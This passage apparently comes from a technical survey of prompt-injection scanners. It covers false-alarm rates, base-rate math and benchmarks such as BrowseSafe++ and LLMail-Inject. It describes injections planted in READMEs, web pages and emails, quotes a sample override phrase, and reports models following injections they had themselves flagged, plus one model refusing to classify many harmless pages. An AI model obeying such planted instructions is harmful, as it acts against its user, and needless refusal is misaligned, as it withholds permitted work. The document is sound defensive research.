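| Scanner | F1 on the ordinary test | Public lookalikes flagged | Written lookalikes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| Word-frequency model | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% |
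| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% |

DeBERTa-v3 flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts in the ordinary test but 31.4% of the public lookalikes. The lookalikes were chosen for their subject, so the higher figure doesn't predict the false-alarm rate in everyday traffic. It is more relevant to a security team's chatbot or a repository where people report vulnerabilities.

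A scanner's false-alarm rate can rise or fall when the kind of text changes. ProtectAI v2 did fairly well on the public lookalikes, but in Liu's test it flagged enough harmless tool outputs to block 69.1% of AgentDojo tasks. Prompt Guard 2 raised almost no false alarms on Liu's tool outputs but flagged one in ten of these prompts. It also missed 63% of the attacks in the ordinary test.

DistilBERT also missed many attacks in programming text. It detected only 43.5% of them, compared with at least 99% of medical, legal and financial attacks, while the much simpler word-frequency model detected 91.6% of the programming attacks. The 43.5% is an average over five training runs that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 15 points, but even a considerably better run would miss many attacks. On legal text, both scanners found nearly all the attacks but flagged about a quarter of the harmless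 texts. Neither problem is visible in DistilBERT's F1 of 0.889 for the four domains together.

The three trained scanners detected 97% to 99% of the disguised attacks, but their training data contained the same kinds of disguise, so this is weak evidence of how they would handle new ones. Format had a larger effect, with DeBERTa-v3 flagging 71.9% of harmless lookalikes inside JSON and 91.8% of those with an official-looking line in front, compared with 38.3% of the full set of lookalikes in their original form. An agent's tools often return JSON, so a test on plain prompts can badly underestimate false alarms.

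PIDS-Bench contains mostly chat prompts, but legitimate repository text can also resemble an attack. The benchmark in *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) consists of 500 real READMEs with malicious steps inserted in the requirements or setup section. Rule-based scanners often flagged the legitimate files because of their commands, file paths and code, according to Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026). AI classifiers raised fewer false alarms but still missed malicious steps, especially in files that a README linked to. The fifteen people who reviewed some of the READMEs found none of the attacks, so having a person check each flag may not help much either.

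### Why a new threshold did not help

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but no threshold that Shire and Kim tried kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging at most 10% of the public lookalikes. They tested every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.002, and the result held for all three trained scanners in every training run. On average, the lowest false-alarm rate that kept F1 high enough was 22.6% for DeBERTa-v3, 24.1% for the word-frequency model and 27.7% for DistilBERT.

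In one training run, DeBERTa-v3 gave 62.8% of all lookalikes a score of 0.1 or less and 32.1% a score of 0.9 or more. The false alarms scored as high as real attacks, so a threshold high enough to let them through would also let through many attacks.

A team could accept a lower F1. DistilBERT can meet the 10% limit on the full set of lookalikes, but it then detects only 78.9% of attacks. That detection rate is optimistic because Shire and Kim chose the threshold for this result using the lookalikes' own labels.

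The word-frequency model treats "tool", "internal", "disregard" and "system" as strong signs of an attack, but people who discuss security often use these words. A question about why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky scored 0.717. DeBERTa-v3 and DistilBERT may rely on similar cues, but Shire and Kim did not examine how those two score text.

### Why more training examples helped only some text

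Another remedy is to train the scanner on harmless prompts that look like attacks. Shire and Kim retrained both neural scanners with 419 additional prompts of the kind they had written for the test, with no overlap between the two sets.

| Scanner | Written lookalikes flagged, before and after | Public lookalikes flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 48.1% → 0.1% | 31.4% → 31.0% |
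| DistilBERT | 48.4% → 1.2% | 46.1% → 39.0% |

On public text, DeBERTa-v3 did not improve, and DistilBERT's smaller gain could be due to differences between training runs (p = 0.13). A team that tested only on examples it wrote itself would wrongly conclude that it had solved the false-alarm problem. Adding 100, 200 or 300 prompts instead of 419 made no consistent difference.

The likely reason is that the scanners learned to recognise the style of the added prompts rather than the general difference between discussing an attack and making one. Public prompts are more varied. Many contain harmless instructions, such as a request to act as some character, and DeBERTa-v3 originally flagged 59.1% of prompts with such an explicit instruction, compared with 24.7% of the others. The source of a prompt still mattered after Shire and Kim accounted for this difference. They did not train the scanners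 on lookalikes from the public collections, which might work better. For a coding agent, the equivalent would be training on real issues, READMEs and templates from the projects where it will work.

### How many flags are false

Even a low false-alarm rate produces mostly false flags if attacks are rare enough. If a share π of texts is hostile, and a scanner has detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*, the share of its flags that are correct (its precision) is

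πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose 1 text in 10,000 is hostile, and a scanner detects 80% of hostile texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In 10,000 texts, it will raise about 100 false flags and, on average, 0.8 true ones, so its precision is about 0.8%. On a test set where half the texts are attacks, the same scanner's precision would be 98.8%.

Published tests are usually much closer to the second case. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors that examine an agent's actions. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) tested text scanners on a combined benchmark that was 88.2% attacks. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the scanners detected only 0.9% to 12.5% of the attacks.

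The GitHub study makes it possible to replace the assumed rate with measured ones. This table keeps the same 80% detection and 1% false alarms:

| Population | Known hostile share | False flags per true flag |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed example | 1 in 10,000 | 125 |
| Issues and pull requests in Google's Gemini CLI project | About 1 in 7,200 | 90 |
| READMEs of the two million most-starred repositories | 1 in 500,000 | 6,250 |
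| Public issues, pull requests and comments on GitHub | 1 in 3.3 million | 41,500 |

The last three rows count only hidden attacks that Nakibly and Babo confirmed, so the true shares are higher. The Gemini CLI figure is a rough estimate from four known attacks, the latest in item number 28,901. Gemini CLI had more of these attacks than any other major project, so its rate is not typical. The assumed rate of 1 in 10,000 is therefore plausible for a project that attackers single out, but far too high for GitHub as a whole.

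A scanner that detects 80% of attacks can raise at most one false alarm per 4.1 million harmless texts if half its flags across all of GitHub are to be correct. Nakibly and Babo's automated steps wrongly labelled 987 of 142.7 million items as attacks, or about one in 145,000. That rate is far below 1%, but the steps still produced 31 wrong labels for every correct one.

A scanner's overall false-alarm rate also depends on the mix of harmless text it reads. If 5% of a project's harmless texts are security discussions, and DeBERTa-v3 flags 31.4% of those and 1.2% of the rest, its overall false-alarm rate is about 2.7%. Jacob and colleagues doubted that any model provider would accept a scanner that wrongly blocks 3% of harmless use. The mix also affected one of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors of agents' actions. With attacks fixed at 2% of sessions, its precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%,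 depending only on how many of the harmless sessions were difficult.

A scanner with low precision can still be practical. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a project with 1,000 new issues and pull requests a month would get about ten false flags, which a maintainer could check. At Gemini CLI's attack rate, the same project would receive a hidden attack about every seven months. But if each flag automatically stopped an agent, about 70 legitimate items would go unprocessed for every attack that arrived, and the model would have resisted some of those attacks anyway.

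## BrowseSafe++ and models that recognise an attack but follow it

In the GitHub replay, GPT-5.6 Luna obeyed eight attacks that it had flagged while screening the same text. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested for this behaviour on a much larger scale, with fifteen models and 9,175 attacked web pages. The benchmark is for browser agents, which read web pages and act on them for a user.

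BrowseSafe++ contains 38,675 pairs of web pages. The pages in each pair are identical except that one contains an injection. In 32,187 pairs, the injection comes from a live website that a browser agent visited between September 2025 and September 2026. The other 6,488 reuse constructed injections from an earlier benchmark, *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025). Each page comes in four formats: HTML, Markdown (text with simple formatting marks), a screenshot, and an accessibility tree (the page outline that browsers give to screen readers).

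### Why the pages come in pairs

In Mozilla.ai's test, a scanner could score well just by distinguishing emails and tables from prompts. Pairing removes that shortcut because a scanner that looks only at topic and layout gives both pages in a pair the same score. Its detection rate then equals its false-alarm rate at every threshold, and it classifies exactly half the pages correctly.

The clean page lacks the planted passage, so a scanner could still do well by flagging any text that gives instructions to an AI. Pairs are harder when the clean page keeps a harmless version of the passage. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) uses pairs of professional emails that differ in one clause, which asserts authority in one version and is neutral in the other. On these emails, Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 had 0.59, both close to chance.

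The way BrowseSafe++ was built may also reveal which pages contain attacks. To protect privacy, a language model rewrote each page and replaced real names and brands with invented ones, but the injection stayed word for word. The attacked page therefore contains a passage in a different style, perhaps with a real brand name, and the clean page does not. A scanner trained on such pairs could learn to detect this difference rather than the attack itself. Inserting a harmless passage of original, unrewritten text into each clean page would prevent this.

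### Which attacks the collection misses

The browser agent's existing injection classifier flagged about 603,000 of the candidate pages. A search for 25 text patterns brought the total to 1.15 million. Three models then voted twice each on whether a page contained an injection, and a page needed four of the six votes to be kept. That left 58,036 pages, which later checks cut to 32,187.

The benchmark can't include attacks that got past the classifier and matched no pattern, or attacks that the voting models overlooked. Of the 38,675 injections, 96% are explicit in style, and only 1% are "stealth" attacks that blend in with the page. Attackers may mostly be that blunt, or the selection process may have missed the subtle attacks.

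Subtle attacks are harder to detect. In the first BrowseSafe, the models' average balanced accuracy (the mean of the detection rate and the share of clean pages passed) was 84.9% for explicit attacks and 74.6% for stealth attacks. Detection rates on BrowseSafe++ are therefore probably higher than they would be for web attacks in general. GPT-5.5 has a further advantage because, as one of the three voting models, it helped choose the attacks it later had to detect.

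The collection may also include text that nobody meant as an attack. People inspected about a tenth of the rewritten pages, but models decided which pages contained injections. In the GitHub study, reviewers rejected nearly all the attack labels a model had assigned. Six votes are a stricter filter than one label, but an article that quotes a sample prompt could still get through.

### Using a model as its own scanner

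Chen and colleagues gave sixteen models a detection prompt and one page at a time, without the user's task. Among these prompted models, GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 in all three text formats, at 0.913 to 0.916, but it also flagged 13.82% to 15.10% of the clean pages. At the higher rate, a task with ten clean pages has about an 80% chance of at least one false alarm, if false alarms are independent. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 19% to 28% of clean pages.

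BrowseSafe-Guard, a much smaller scanner with 0.8 billion parameters, did better. The team trained it on 29,500 pairs that were not in the test. Its F1 was 0.983 on HTML, with 1.35% false alarms, and 0.933 on Markdown, with 7.40% false alarms. At a stricter threshold, which the team chose in advance using pairs from the training data, it flagged only 0.88% of clean Markdown pages, and its F1 implies that it still detected about 84% of attacks. It costs roughly $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with at least $18.95 for the frontier models.

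BrowseSafe-Guard's training and test attacks come from one collection, which gives it the same advantage PIGuard had on BIPIA. It also scored five points higher on HTML than on the other text formats, while GPT-6 Astra scored about the same on all three. HTML may give the trained scanner an extra clue, possibly the unrewritten patch. Tests on pages from another source would show how much of its lead depends on training and testing on the same collection.

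### When the model refuses to judge

Claude Fable 5.1 often refused to classify a page at all. On HTML, it refused 41.99% of attacked pages and 18.23% of clean ones. A system that relies on it as a scanner still has to block or pass those pages, and the choice changes the result:

| How a refusal counts | Attacked pages flagged | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the score | 90% | 6.5% |
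| As a flag | 94% | 23.6% |
| As a pass | 52% | 5.3% |

The first two rows follow from the published scores, and the third from the refusal rates. When refusals count as flags, the false-alarm rate is 23.57%, which is the 18.23% of clean pages refused plus 6.53% of the remaining 81.77%. F1 falls from 0.904 when refusals are left out to 0.866 when they count as flags.

If the results leave out pages the model refused to judge, they don't describe a scanner anyone could deploy, because a deployed scanner has to handle every page. But counting refusals as flags credits the model with detecting attacks it may never have assessed. The first BrowseSafe also counted refusals as flags.

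The refusals may come from separate safety classifiers that Anthropic runs alongside Fable 5, rather than from the model itself. These classifiers are cautious and block some harmless security requests. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 describes safeguards meant to block the same risky exchanges. A prompt about detecting attacks, followed by a page that contains one, could plausibly trigger such safeguards.

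### Flagged against followed

In the central experiment, each of fifteen models classified the Markdown version of every attacked page. In a separate call, the same model acted as a browsing assistant and carried out a user's task on that page. GPT-5.4 then judged whether the assistant's answer or tool calls followed the injection. For each model, a page falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the model flagged the page and whether it followed the injection. The table leaves out pages where the model refused the task or the outcome was unclear.

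The models followed 11,035 injections in total, and the same model had flagged 8,182 of them (74.15%) in the separate test. The next table sets the share of pages that each of seven models both flagged and followed beside its classification results on Markdown. Half the test pages are attacks, so the detection rate is approximately

2 × accuracy + false-alarm rate − 1

For Sonnet 5, this gives a detection rate of 2 × 0.8855 + 0.2098 − 1, or 98%. Refusals skew the mix of pages for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, so their detection rates are calculated using F1 as well.

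| Model | Attacked pages flagged | Clean pages flagged | Flagged and followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98% | 21.0% | 19.74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 3.8% | 15.83% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (answered pages) | 89% | 8.5% | 12.66% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 93% | 15.4% | 6.12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 19.2% | 2.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 21.2% | 1.97% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 15.1% | 1.59% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 detected attacks about equally well, but Sonnet 5 flagged the attack and still followed it on ten times as many pages. A team that chose its agent by detection score would miss this difference. Llama 3.1 8B failed in another way, flagging only about 16% of attacks and both missing and following the injection on 18.95% of eligible pages.

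The 74.15% is close to the detection rate on all attacked pages, which averaged about 78% across the fifteen models. The models had therefore flagged the injections they followed almost as often as injections in general. This suggests that flagging an injection in one call had little connection with resisting it in the other, but the comparison is rough because models that followed more injections count for more in the 74.15%. Sonnet 5 alone could account for up to about 1,800 of the 8,182 cases. A better comparison would check, for each model separately, whether it follows the attacks it flags less often than the attacks it misses. Even that would be imprecise for the models that detect the most attacks, since they miss so few. Sonnet 5 missed fewer than 200 pages.

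A flag also doesn't prove that the model recognised the injection, because something else on the page may have triggered the flag. Sonnet 5 flagged 21% of the clean copies. If those false alarms are spread evenly, it recognised and followed the injection on about 16% of pages rather than 19.74%. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged about 94% of attacked pages but also 69% of clean ones, so its flags are weak evidence that it recognised an injection. A stricter count would credit a model with recognising an injection only if it flags the attacked page and doesn't flag its clean copy.

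Detection also depends on the page format. Of the attacks GPT-OSS 20B detected, it caught 18.49% in only one of the three text formats. Using HTML instead of Markdown for the classification would therefore move some pages to a different cell.

A page in the "not followed" column may not show strong resistance either. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) distinguishes rejecting an instruction from "incidental bypass", in which the agent doesn't follow the planted instruction because it is occupied with an unrelated task. An attacker who tied the instruction more closely to the task might succeed.

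### Two prompts and two definitions of success

The classification prompt tells the model that it is a security classifier, defines prompt injection and gives examples. The task prompt tells the model that it has access to the user's accounts and tools and should carry out every step without pausing for confirmation. It doesn't warn about injections. A second message then tells the model to go ahead and finish everything.

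The experiment therefore compares a model told to look for attacks with a model told to carry out a task. It shows that a model able to recognise an injection can still follow it during a task, but not whether the model noticed the injection at the time. Protective instructions greatly reduced attack success in INFUSE, so a warning in the task prompt might help the agent resist many of the injections it can recognise. Repeating the tasks with the detection policy added to the prompt would test this.

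The definition of "followed" is broad. GPT-5.4 had to count "any movement toward the injected instruction", including an attempted tool call or a tone, format or topic specified only in the injection. If a page contains instructions to answer in rhyme and email the user's contacts to an attacker, an assistant that answers in rhyme but sends nothing has followed the injection under this rule.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues gave the agents a sandbox with working tools and used a stricter definition, counting an attack as successful only if the agent achieved the attacker's whole goal. With the original, unrevised attacks, Sonnet 5 did so in 2.05% of 1,024 tasks, about a tenth of its flagged-and-followed rate. The two experiments also differ in that the sandbox prompt includes an instruction to treat retrieved content as external information, and refused tasks count as failed attacks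 instead of being excluded from the total.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, measured the effect of the definition of attack success alone by scoring the same Qwen3-8B runs in two ways. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, attack success was 48% when partial compliance counted and 34% when the agent had to achieve the full goal. The ratio between these rates is much smaller than Sonnet 5's, but partial compliance still required a harmful tool call containing the attacker's details, which is more than GPT-5.4 required.

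A loose definition should also have raised every model's figure, but while GPT-5.5 went from 0.49% in the sandbox to 1.97% flagged and followed, Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changed, from 2.93% to 2.90%. Sonnet 5 may partly comply unusually often, or it may react more strongly to a prompt that tells it to act. GPT-5.4 also had to record whether each attack achieved its full goal, so comparing its two labels on the same runs would help to separate these explanations. Until then, 19.74% is best read as the share of pages that Sonnet 5 flagged and on which the injection had some visible effect on its behaviour, whether or not the attack achieved its full goal.

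A single model judge adds its own errors, as INFUSE found. Testers can check for these by running the agent on the same task with the clean copy of the page, then asking GPT-5.4 whether the agent followed the injection, which the clean copy doesn't contain. Any "yes" is a judging error or a coincidence.

### Why the two abilities can separate

Models can also fail to act on risks they recognise when there is no prompt injection. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested older models on 328 cases in which an agent had taken a risky action, such as deleting files without checking them. The models recognised the risk more than 98% of the time when asked about a short description of the action, and 60.3% to 88.4% of the time when shown the full record of the run. When placed in the same situation as agents, they acted safely in only 4.8% to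 25.6% of cases. The team had selected situations in which agents had already gone wrong, so these last figures exaggerate how often agents fail in general, but the difference between how often the models recognised the risk and how often they acted safely is still large.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, looked inside five open models for the gap between recognising an attack and resisting it. They took runs in which a model obeyed an attack and replaced its activations at one layer with the average from runs in which it had resisted. If the model then resisted, that layer had some effect on the outcome. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, a simple classifier could tell attacks from harmless text at every layer with at least 80% accuracy. Replacing the activations had little effect up to layer 18, but at layer 24 it made the model resist about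 90% of the time. A model can therefore contain the information that an attack is present well before the layers that most affect whether it obeys.

This is weaker evidence for web pages, because most of these attacks were in the user's own message. When the injections were in retrieved documents, the replacement worked no better than random values of the same size.

Whether an agent obeys can also depend on what happens after it reads the page. Jia and colleagues replayed agents up to the moment they read an injection, then let each one continue several times from there. If *p* is the chance that the agent follows the injection from a given starting point, and *ȳ* is the overall share of runs in which it does, the share of the variation already settled at that moment is

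V = Var(p) / (ȳ(1 − ȳ))

V is 1 if the agent always follows half the injections and never follows the other half, and 0 if it follows every injection half the time. For Qwen3-8B, V was 0.91 with reasoning off and 0.62 with it on. So with reasoning on, 38% of the variation arose after the agent had read the injection, where a scanner that checks only the incoming text can't detect it.

For agents that reason, a second run gave a different outcome up to 35% of the time. A table comparing flagging with following, based on one run per page, can still estimate a model's average rates, but many pages could land in a different cell on a rerun. This randomness also weakens any measured link between flagging and following, so the lack of a link in single runs may be partly due to noise.

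The gap between recognising an attack and resisting it is a reason to use a scanner even if it runs on the same model as the agent. Tang and colleagues had each model check its own proposed actions in a separate call, with the situation restated in general terms, and send back the risky ones. GPT-4o then behaved safely in 72.3% of cases, up from 9.1%. In BrowseSafe++, blocking every page that the agent's own model had flagged would have kept out 8,182 of the 11,035 injections that agents followed. With Sonnet 5 as both scanner and agent, it would also have blocked about one clean page in five.

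## Matching scanner verdicts to what the model did

In BrowseSafe++, Zhang and colleagues found that models had flagged, in a separate test, 74.15% of the injections they followed. Testers need this kind of figure, the share of *working* attacks that a scanner flags, to work out what the scanner adds to a model's own resistance. An ordinary detection rate can be very different because it also counts attacks the model would have ignored.

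### The formula and a worked example

Let *A* be the attack success rate without a scanner, and *s* the share of working attacks that the scanner flags. If the scanner blocks everything it flags, only the working attacks it misses still succeed:

Attack success with the scanner = A(1 − s)

Reduction due to the scanner = As

Qin and colleagues use the same identity in BASIS. It leaves out flags on attacks that would have failed anyway, because blocking those can't lower attack success.

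Suppose a scanner flags 700 of 1,000 attacks, and a team tries it with two models:

| | Resistant model | Susceptible model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that work without the scanner | 20 | 400 |
| Working attacks that the scanner flags | 8 (s = 40%) | 280 (s = 70%) |
| Attack success without the scanner | 2.0% | 40% |
| Attack success with the scanner | 1.2% | 12% |
| Attacks that fail with the scanner on | 988 | 880 |
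| Attacks that would have failed anyway | 980 | 600 |

If the team credits the scanner with every failed attack, it will report that the scanner stopped 98.8% of attacks on the resistant model and 88.0% on the susceptible one. The scanner then seems to work better with the resistant model, although it prevented only eight attacks there, compared with 280 on the susceptible model. Counting flags is also misleading, because 692 of the 700 flags with the resistant model are on attacks that would have failed anyway.

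The scanner's detection rate is 70% in both cases, which says little about the resistant model. If *u* is the share of failing attacks that the scanner flags, the overall detection rate is

d = As + (1 − A)u

When A is 2%, the failing attacks make up 98% of this average, so flagging all of the working attacks instead of none would raise the scanner's detection rate by only two percentage points.

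### Working attacks in an email contest

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, describe a public contest whose data show how far *s* and the detection rate can differ. Participants wrote emails meant to make a simulated assistant send a message of the attacker's choosing. The assistant's model processed each email even if a scanner had flagged it, so the contest amounted to a very large log-only run. These are the approximate totals from its first phase, for emails that reached the model:

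| | Emails | Attack worked |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 183,000 | 21,400 (11.7%) |
| Not flagged | 180,000 | 3,000 (1.7%) |

The scanners flagged 50% of these emails but 88% of the ones that worked. Blocking reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 6.7% to 0.8%. A tester who put the overall 50% into the formula in place of *s* would have predicted 3.3%, about four times the actual rate.

Abdelnabi and colleagues see a trade-off between avoiding detection and achieving the attack's goal. Participants knew which defences they faced, and an instruction mild enough to get past a scanner may also have less effect on the model. But some of the gap may come from the totals combining different parts of the contest. One of the five defences marks emails as data in the prompt and flags nothing. With one of the two models, almost no attacks worked against that defence when the assistant had many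 emails to read. If the "not flagged" row includes those submissions, they lower its success rate for reasons unrelated to any scanner. Calculating *s* separately for each scanner and model is safer.

After the contest, the team ran each scanner on the 25,323 first-phase attacks that had made the assistant call its email tool. This measures *s* almost directly, though with a slightly looser definition of a working attack. A commercial text classifier flagged 60.4% of these attacks, and a language model acting as a judge flagged 99.4%. Neither raised any false alarms on a set of synthetic emails.

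### How to measure *A* and *s*

A tester can run every attack under three conditions and keep everything else the same:

- *No scanner.* These runs give the attack success rate, A.
- *Log-only.* The tester looks up which of the working attacks the scanner flagged, which gives *s*.
- *Blocking.* The scanner acts on its flags as it would in normal use. These runs show whether attack success really falls to A(1 − s) and how many of the user's tasks the agent still completes.

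The attack success rate should be the same in the log-only runs as in the runs with no scanner, apart from chance variation. If it isn't, the scanner is probably affecting the agent, for example by changing the format of the text or slowing a tool until it times out.

If more attacks succeed in the blocking runs than the formula predicts, the planted text may be reaching the agent by a route that the scanner doesn't cover. For example, when the scanner blocks one tool's output, the agent may open the same file with another tool.

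In the log-only runs, the tester has to check the order of events, because a flag would have prevented an attack only if it came before the agent carried out the attacker's instruction. A false alarm on harmless text earlier in the run might also have stopped the agent before it reached the attack. The tester should count these cases separately, because the scanner would have stopped the attack by accident and would probably have stopped the user's task too.

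Because an agent's behaviour varies between identical runs, each attack needs several. If attack *i* works in a share *pᵢ* of its unblocked runs, and *fᵢ* is 1 if the scanner flags it and 0 if not, then

A = average of pᵢ

s = Σpᵢfᵢ / Σpᵢ

For example, if a flagged attack works in three of ten runs and an unflagged one works in one of ten, A is 20% and *s* is 75%. If the scanner is itself a language model, its verdict may also vary between runs, so the tester should use the verdict from each run. Ten runs of one attack are not ten independent attacks, so the tester should treat the attacks, not the runs, as the sample when calculating a confidence interval.

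Log-only runs measure a small benefit more precisely than a comparison between separate sets of runs. In the example with the resistant model, a fall from 20 successes to 12 could easily be due to chance. A log would show directly that the scanner flagged eight of the 20 successful attacks, although 20 are too few for a precise estimate of *s*.

### Why the formula fails for scanners that warn

The formula assumes that a flagged attack can't succeed, but an attack that reaches the model with a warning still can. If *w* is the share of flagged working attacks that succeed despite the warning, attack success becomes

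A(1 − s) + Asw

With the susceptible model in the example, a warning that stops half of the 280 flagged attacks would reduce attack success from 40% to 26%, while blocking would reduce it to 12%. The tester can't measure *w* from a log-only run, because the model never sees a warning, so the tester needs runs in which the scanner issues its warnings. These runs could also reveal attacks that work only because the warning drew attention to them.

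Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, show how much the effect of a warning depends on the model. They tested six models on the hardest of their AgentDojo attacks, with 3,408 attack attempts and 291 clean runs for each combination of model and defence. One defence added a safety reminder to every tool result. Another inserted a short passage about injections at the start of the model's reasoning, either on every turn or only after a probe of the model's internal state indicated an attack. When the probe triggered the passage, it stayed in use for the next three turns as well. Each cell gives attack success and then utility on clean tasks:

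| Model | No defence | Reminder on every tool result | Passage on every turn | Passage when the probe flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% / 65.6% | 18.2% / 68.0% | 3.6% / 54.3% | 2.9% / 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.7% / 50.7% | 8.5% / 47.9% | 2.3% / 29.2% | 3.2% / 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2% / 93.8% | 7.6% / 90.7% | 2.7% / 82.6% | 3.0% / 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% / 92.4% | 0.1% / 89.0% | 0.0% / 82.4% | 0.0% / 89.7% |
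| GPT-oss-20B | 44.0% / 70.6% | 15.0% / 66.3% | 7.0% / 56.0% | 7.0% / 66.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.9% / 91.4% | 0.0% / 93.5% | 0.0% / 91.1% | 0.0% / 91.8% |

The reminder accompanied every attack, so *s* was effectively 100%, and the formula for a blocking scanner would predict no successful attacks. But attacks still succeeded against Qwen3-8B, about 39% as many as without the reminder. Almost none succeeded against Qwen3.5-27B, and the reminder had no detectable benefit for Qwen3.5-2B.

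Inserting the passage only when the probe flagged something, rather than on every turn, changed attack success by no more than one percentage point but raised utility for all six models, by up to 21 points. To measure what a warning scanner's verdicts contribute, a tester therefore also needs runs in which every text carries the warning. Without those runs, the tester may credit the scanner with a reduction in attack success that the warning alone would have achieved.

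A warning may fail because the model has already recognised the attack. Gupta and Tembey cite an analysis by Dong and colleagues of 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had just received an injection and the probe had flagged it. In 47.0% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk in its reasoning but did nothing to defend against it. In another 30.9%, its reasoning didn't mention the risk. A warning could supply missing information in the second group, but in the first it would mostly repeat what the model had already written. These cases also fill a gap in BrowseSafe++, which tested recognition and obedience in separate calls, because Qwen3-8B recognised the risk while carrying out the task.

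### *Confidently Wrong*: scanners that flag weak and strong attacks alike

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested whether scanners mostly miss attacks that are too weak to work. The test used 210 injections from BIPIA, each placed at the end of an email or table. Sixty were meant to insert scams or misinformation into the model's answer. The other 150 were meant to change its form, for example by making the model reply in emoji, in another language or in Base64, a way of encoding data as text.

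ProtectAI v2 and the two sizes of Prompt Guard 2 scored each document. Biswas gave each scanner a fixed threshold, set so that it flagged 1% of a separate collection of harmless prompts. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, summarised the same documents with no instructions about injections. A program checked for visible signs that an attack had worked, such as emoji, and a language model judged the attacks that leave no such sign. Biswas also ran the models on the clean documents and subtracted the rate at which the same behaviour appeared there, which was close to zero.

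The attacks succeeded 41% of the time on the 7B model and 43% on the 3B model, with 95% intervals of about seven points either way. The table divides them by the scanner's verdict:

| Scanner | Model | Success among missed attacks | Success among caught attacks | Working attacks caught (*s*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 7B | 38% | 46% | 36% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 3B | 43% | 43% | 32% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 7B | 44% | 37% | 40% |
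| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 3B | 41% | 45% | 47% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 7B | 42% | 27% | 3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 3B | 44% | 18% | 2% |

Attacks that the two larger scanners missed succeeded 38% to 44% of the time (the lower figure is 39% in the paper's text), and those they caught succeeded 37% to 46% of the time. The smallest scanner caught only 11 attacks, so its figures for caught attacks are very imprecise.

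Biswas concludes that the scanners offer no selective protection, since they block working and failing attacks at the same rate. They can still offer some protection. According to the formula, Prompt Guard 2 (86M) would cut attack success on the 7B model from 41% to 25%. When flags are unrelated to success, *s* roughly equals the overall detection rate, as with the susceptible model in the worked example.

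The data are also consistent with some selectivity. Biswas notes that the intervals for missed and caught attacks overlap in every row, but overlap doesn't show that the rates are equal. For ProtectAI v2 on the 7B model, the difference is eight points, with a 95% interval of roughly −6 to 22. *s* also depends heavily on how many of the 30 emoji attacks a scanner catches, because those attacks worked every time and account for about a third of all successes.

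ProtectAI v2 flagged 32% of the attacked documents and 40% of the clean ones. Blocking 40% of all documents at random would have stopped about as many working attacks, so ProtectAI v2 showed no ability to recognise injections. Prompt Guard 2 (86M) flagged 44% of attacked documents and 14.5% of clean ones, so its flags do help distinguish the two. A reduction in attack success therefore means little without the scanner's false-alarm rate on similar clean text.

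Flags and success may have had so little connection partly because the scanners react to harmful content and not to whether the text redirects the model. An instruction to reply in emoji sounds harmless but works very well. ProtectAI v2 gave harmless-sounding instructions like this an average score of 0.523 when they were alone and 0.070 when they were inside a document. In another test, Biswas surrounded them with 600 characters of text. The average score was 0.007 when the text was a coherent document and 0.600 when it was neutral padding, so the extra length did not cause the lower score.

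The missed attacks also had average scores of only about 0.001 to 0.007, so having a person review borderline cases would not have caught most of them.

Unlike a coding agent, the models in this test had no tools, and an unwanted emoji does less harm than a leaked key. The weaknesses that lead a model to reply in emoji may also differ from those that lead an agent to run a command. Matching verdicts to outcomes would work just as well for agents, but the equal success rates found here may not hold for them.

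### BASIS: predicting whether an attack will work

BASIS is a scanner designed to flag the attacks that a particular model would follow and let the others through. Qin and colleagues call an attack that the model follows a "breach" and one that it resists "safe". They report two main measures:

- *Residual attack success* is the share of all attacks that breach the model and get past the scanner, or A(1 − s).
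- *FPR-S* is the share of resisted attacks that the scanner rejects. Unlike an ordinary false-alarm rate, it doesn't count clean texts.

BASIS takes its information from the model's attention while it reads the prompt. For each attention head, it adds up the attention from the last token to the developer's instructions (*I*) and to the untrusted data (*D*), and calculates

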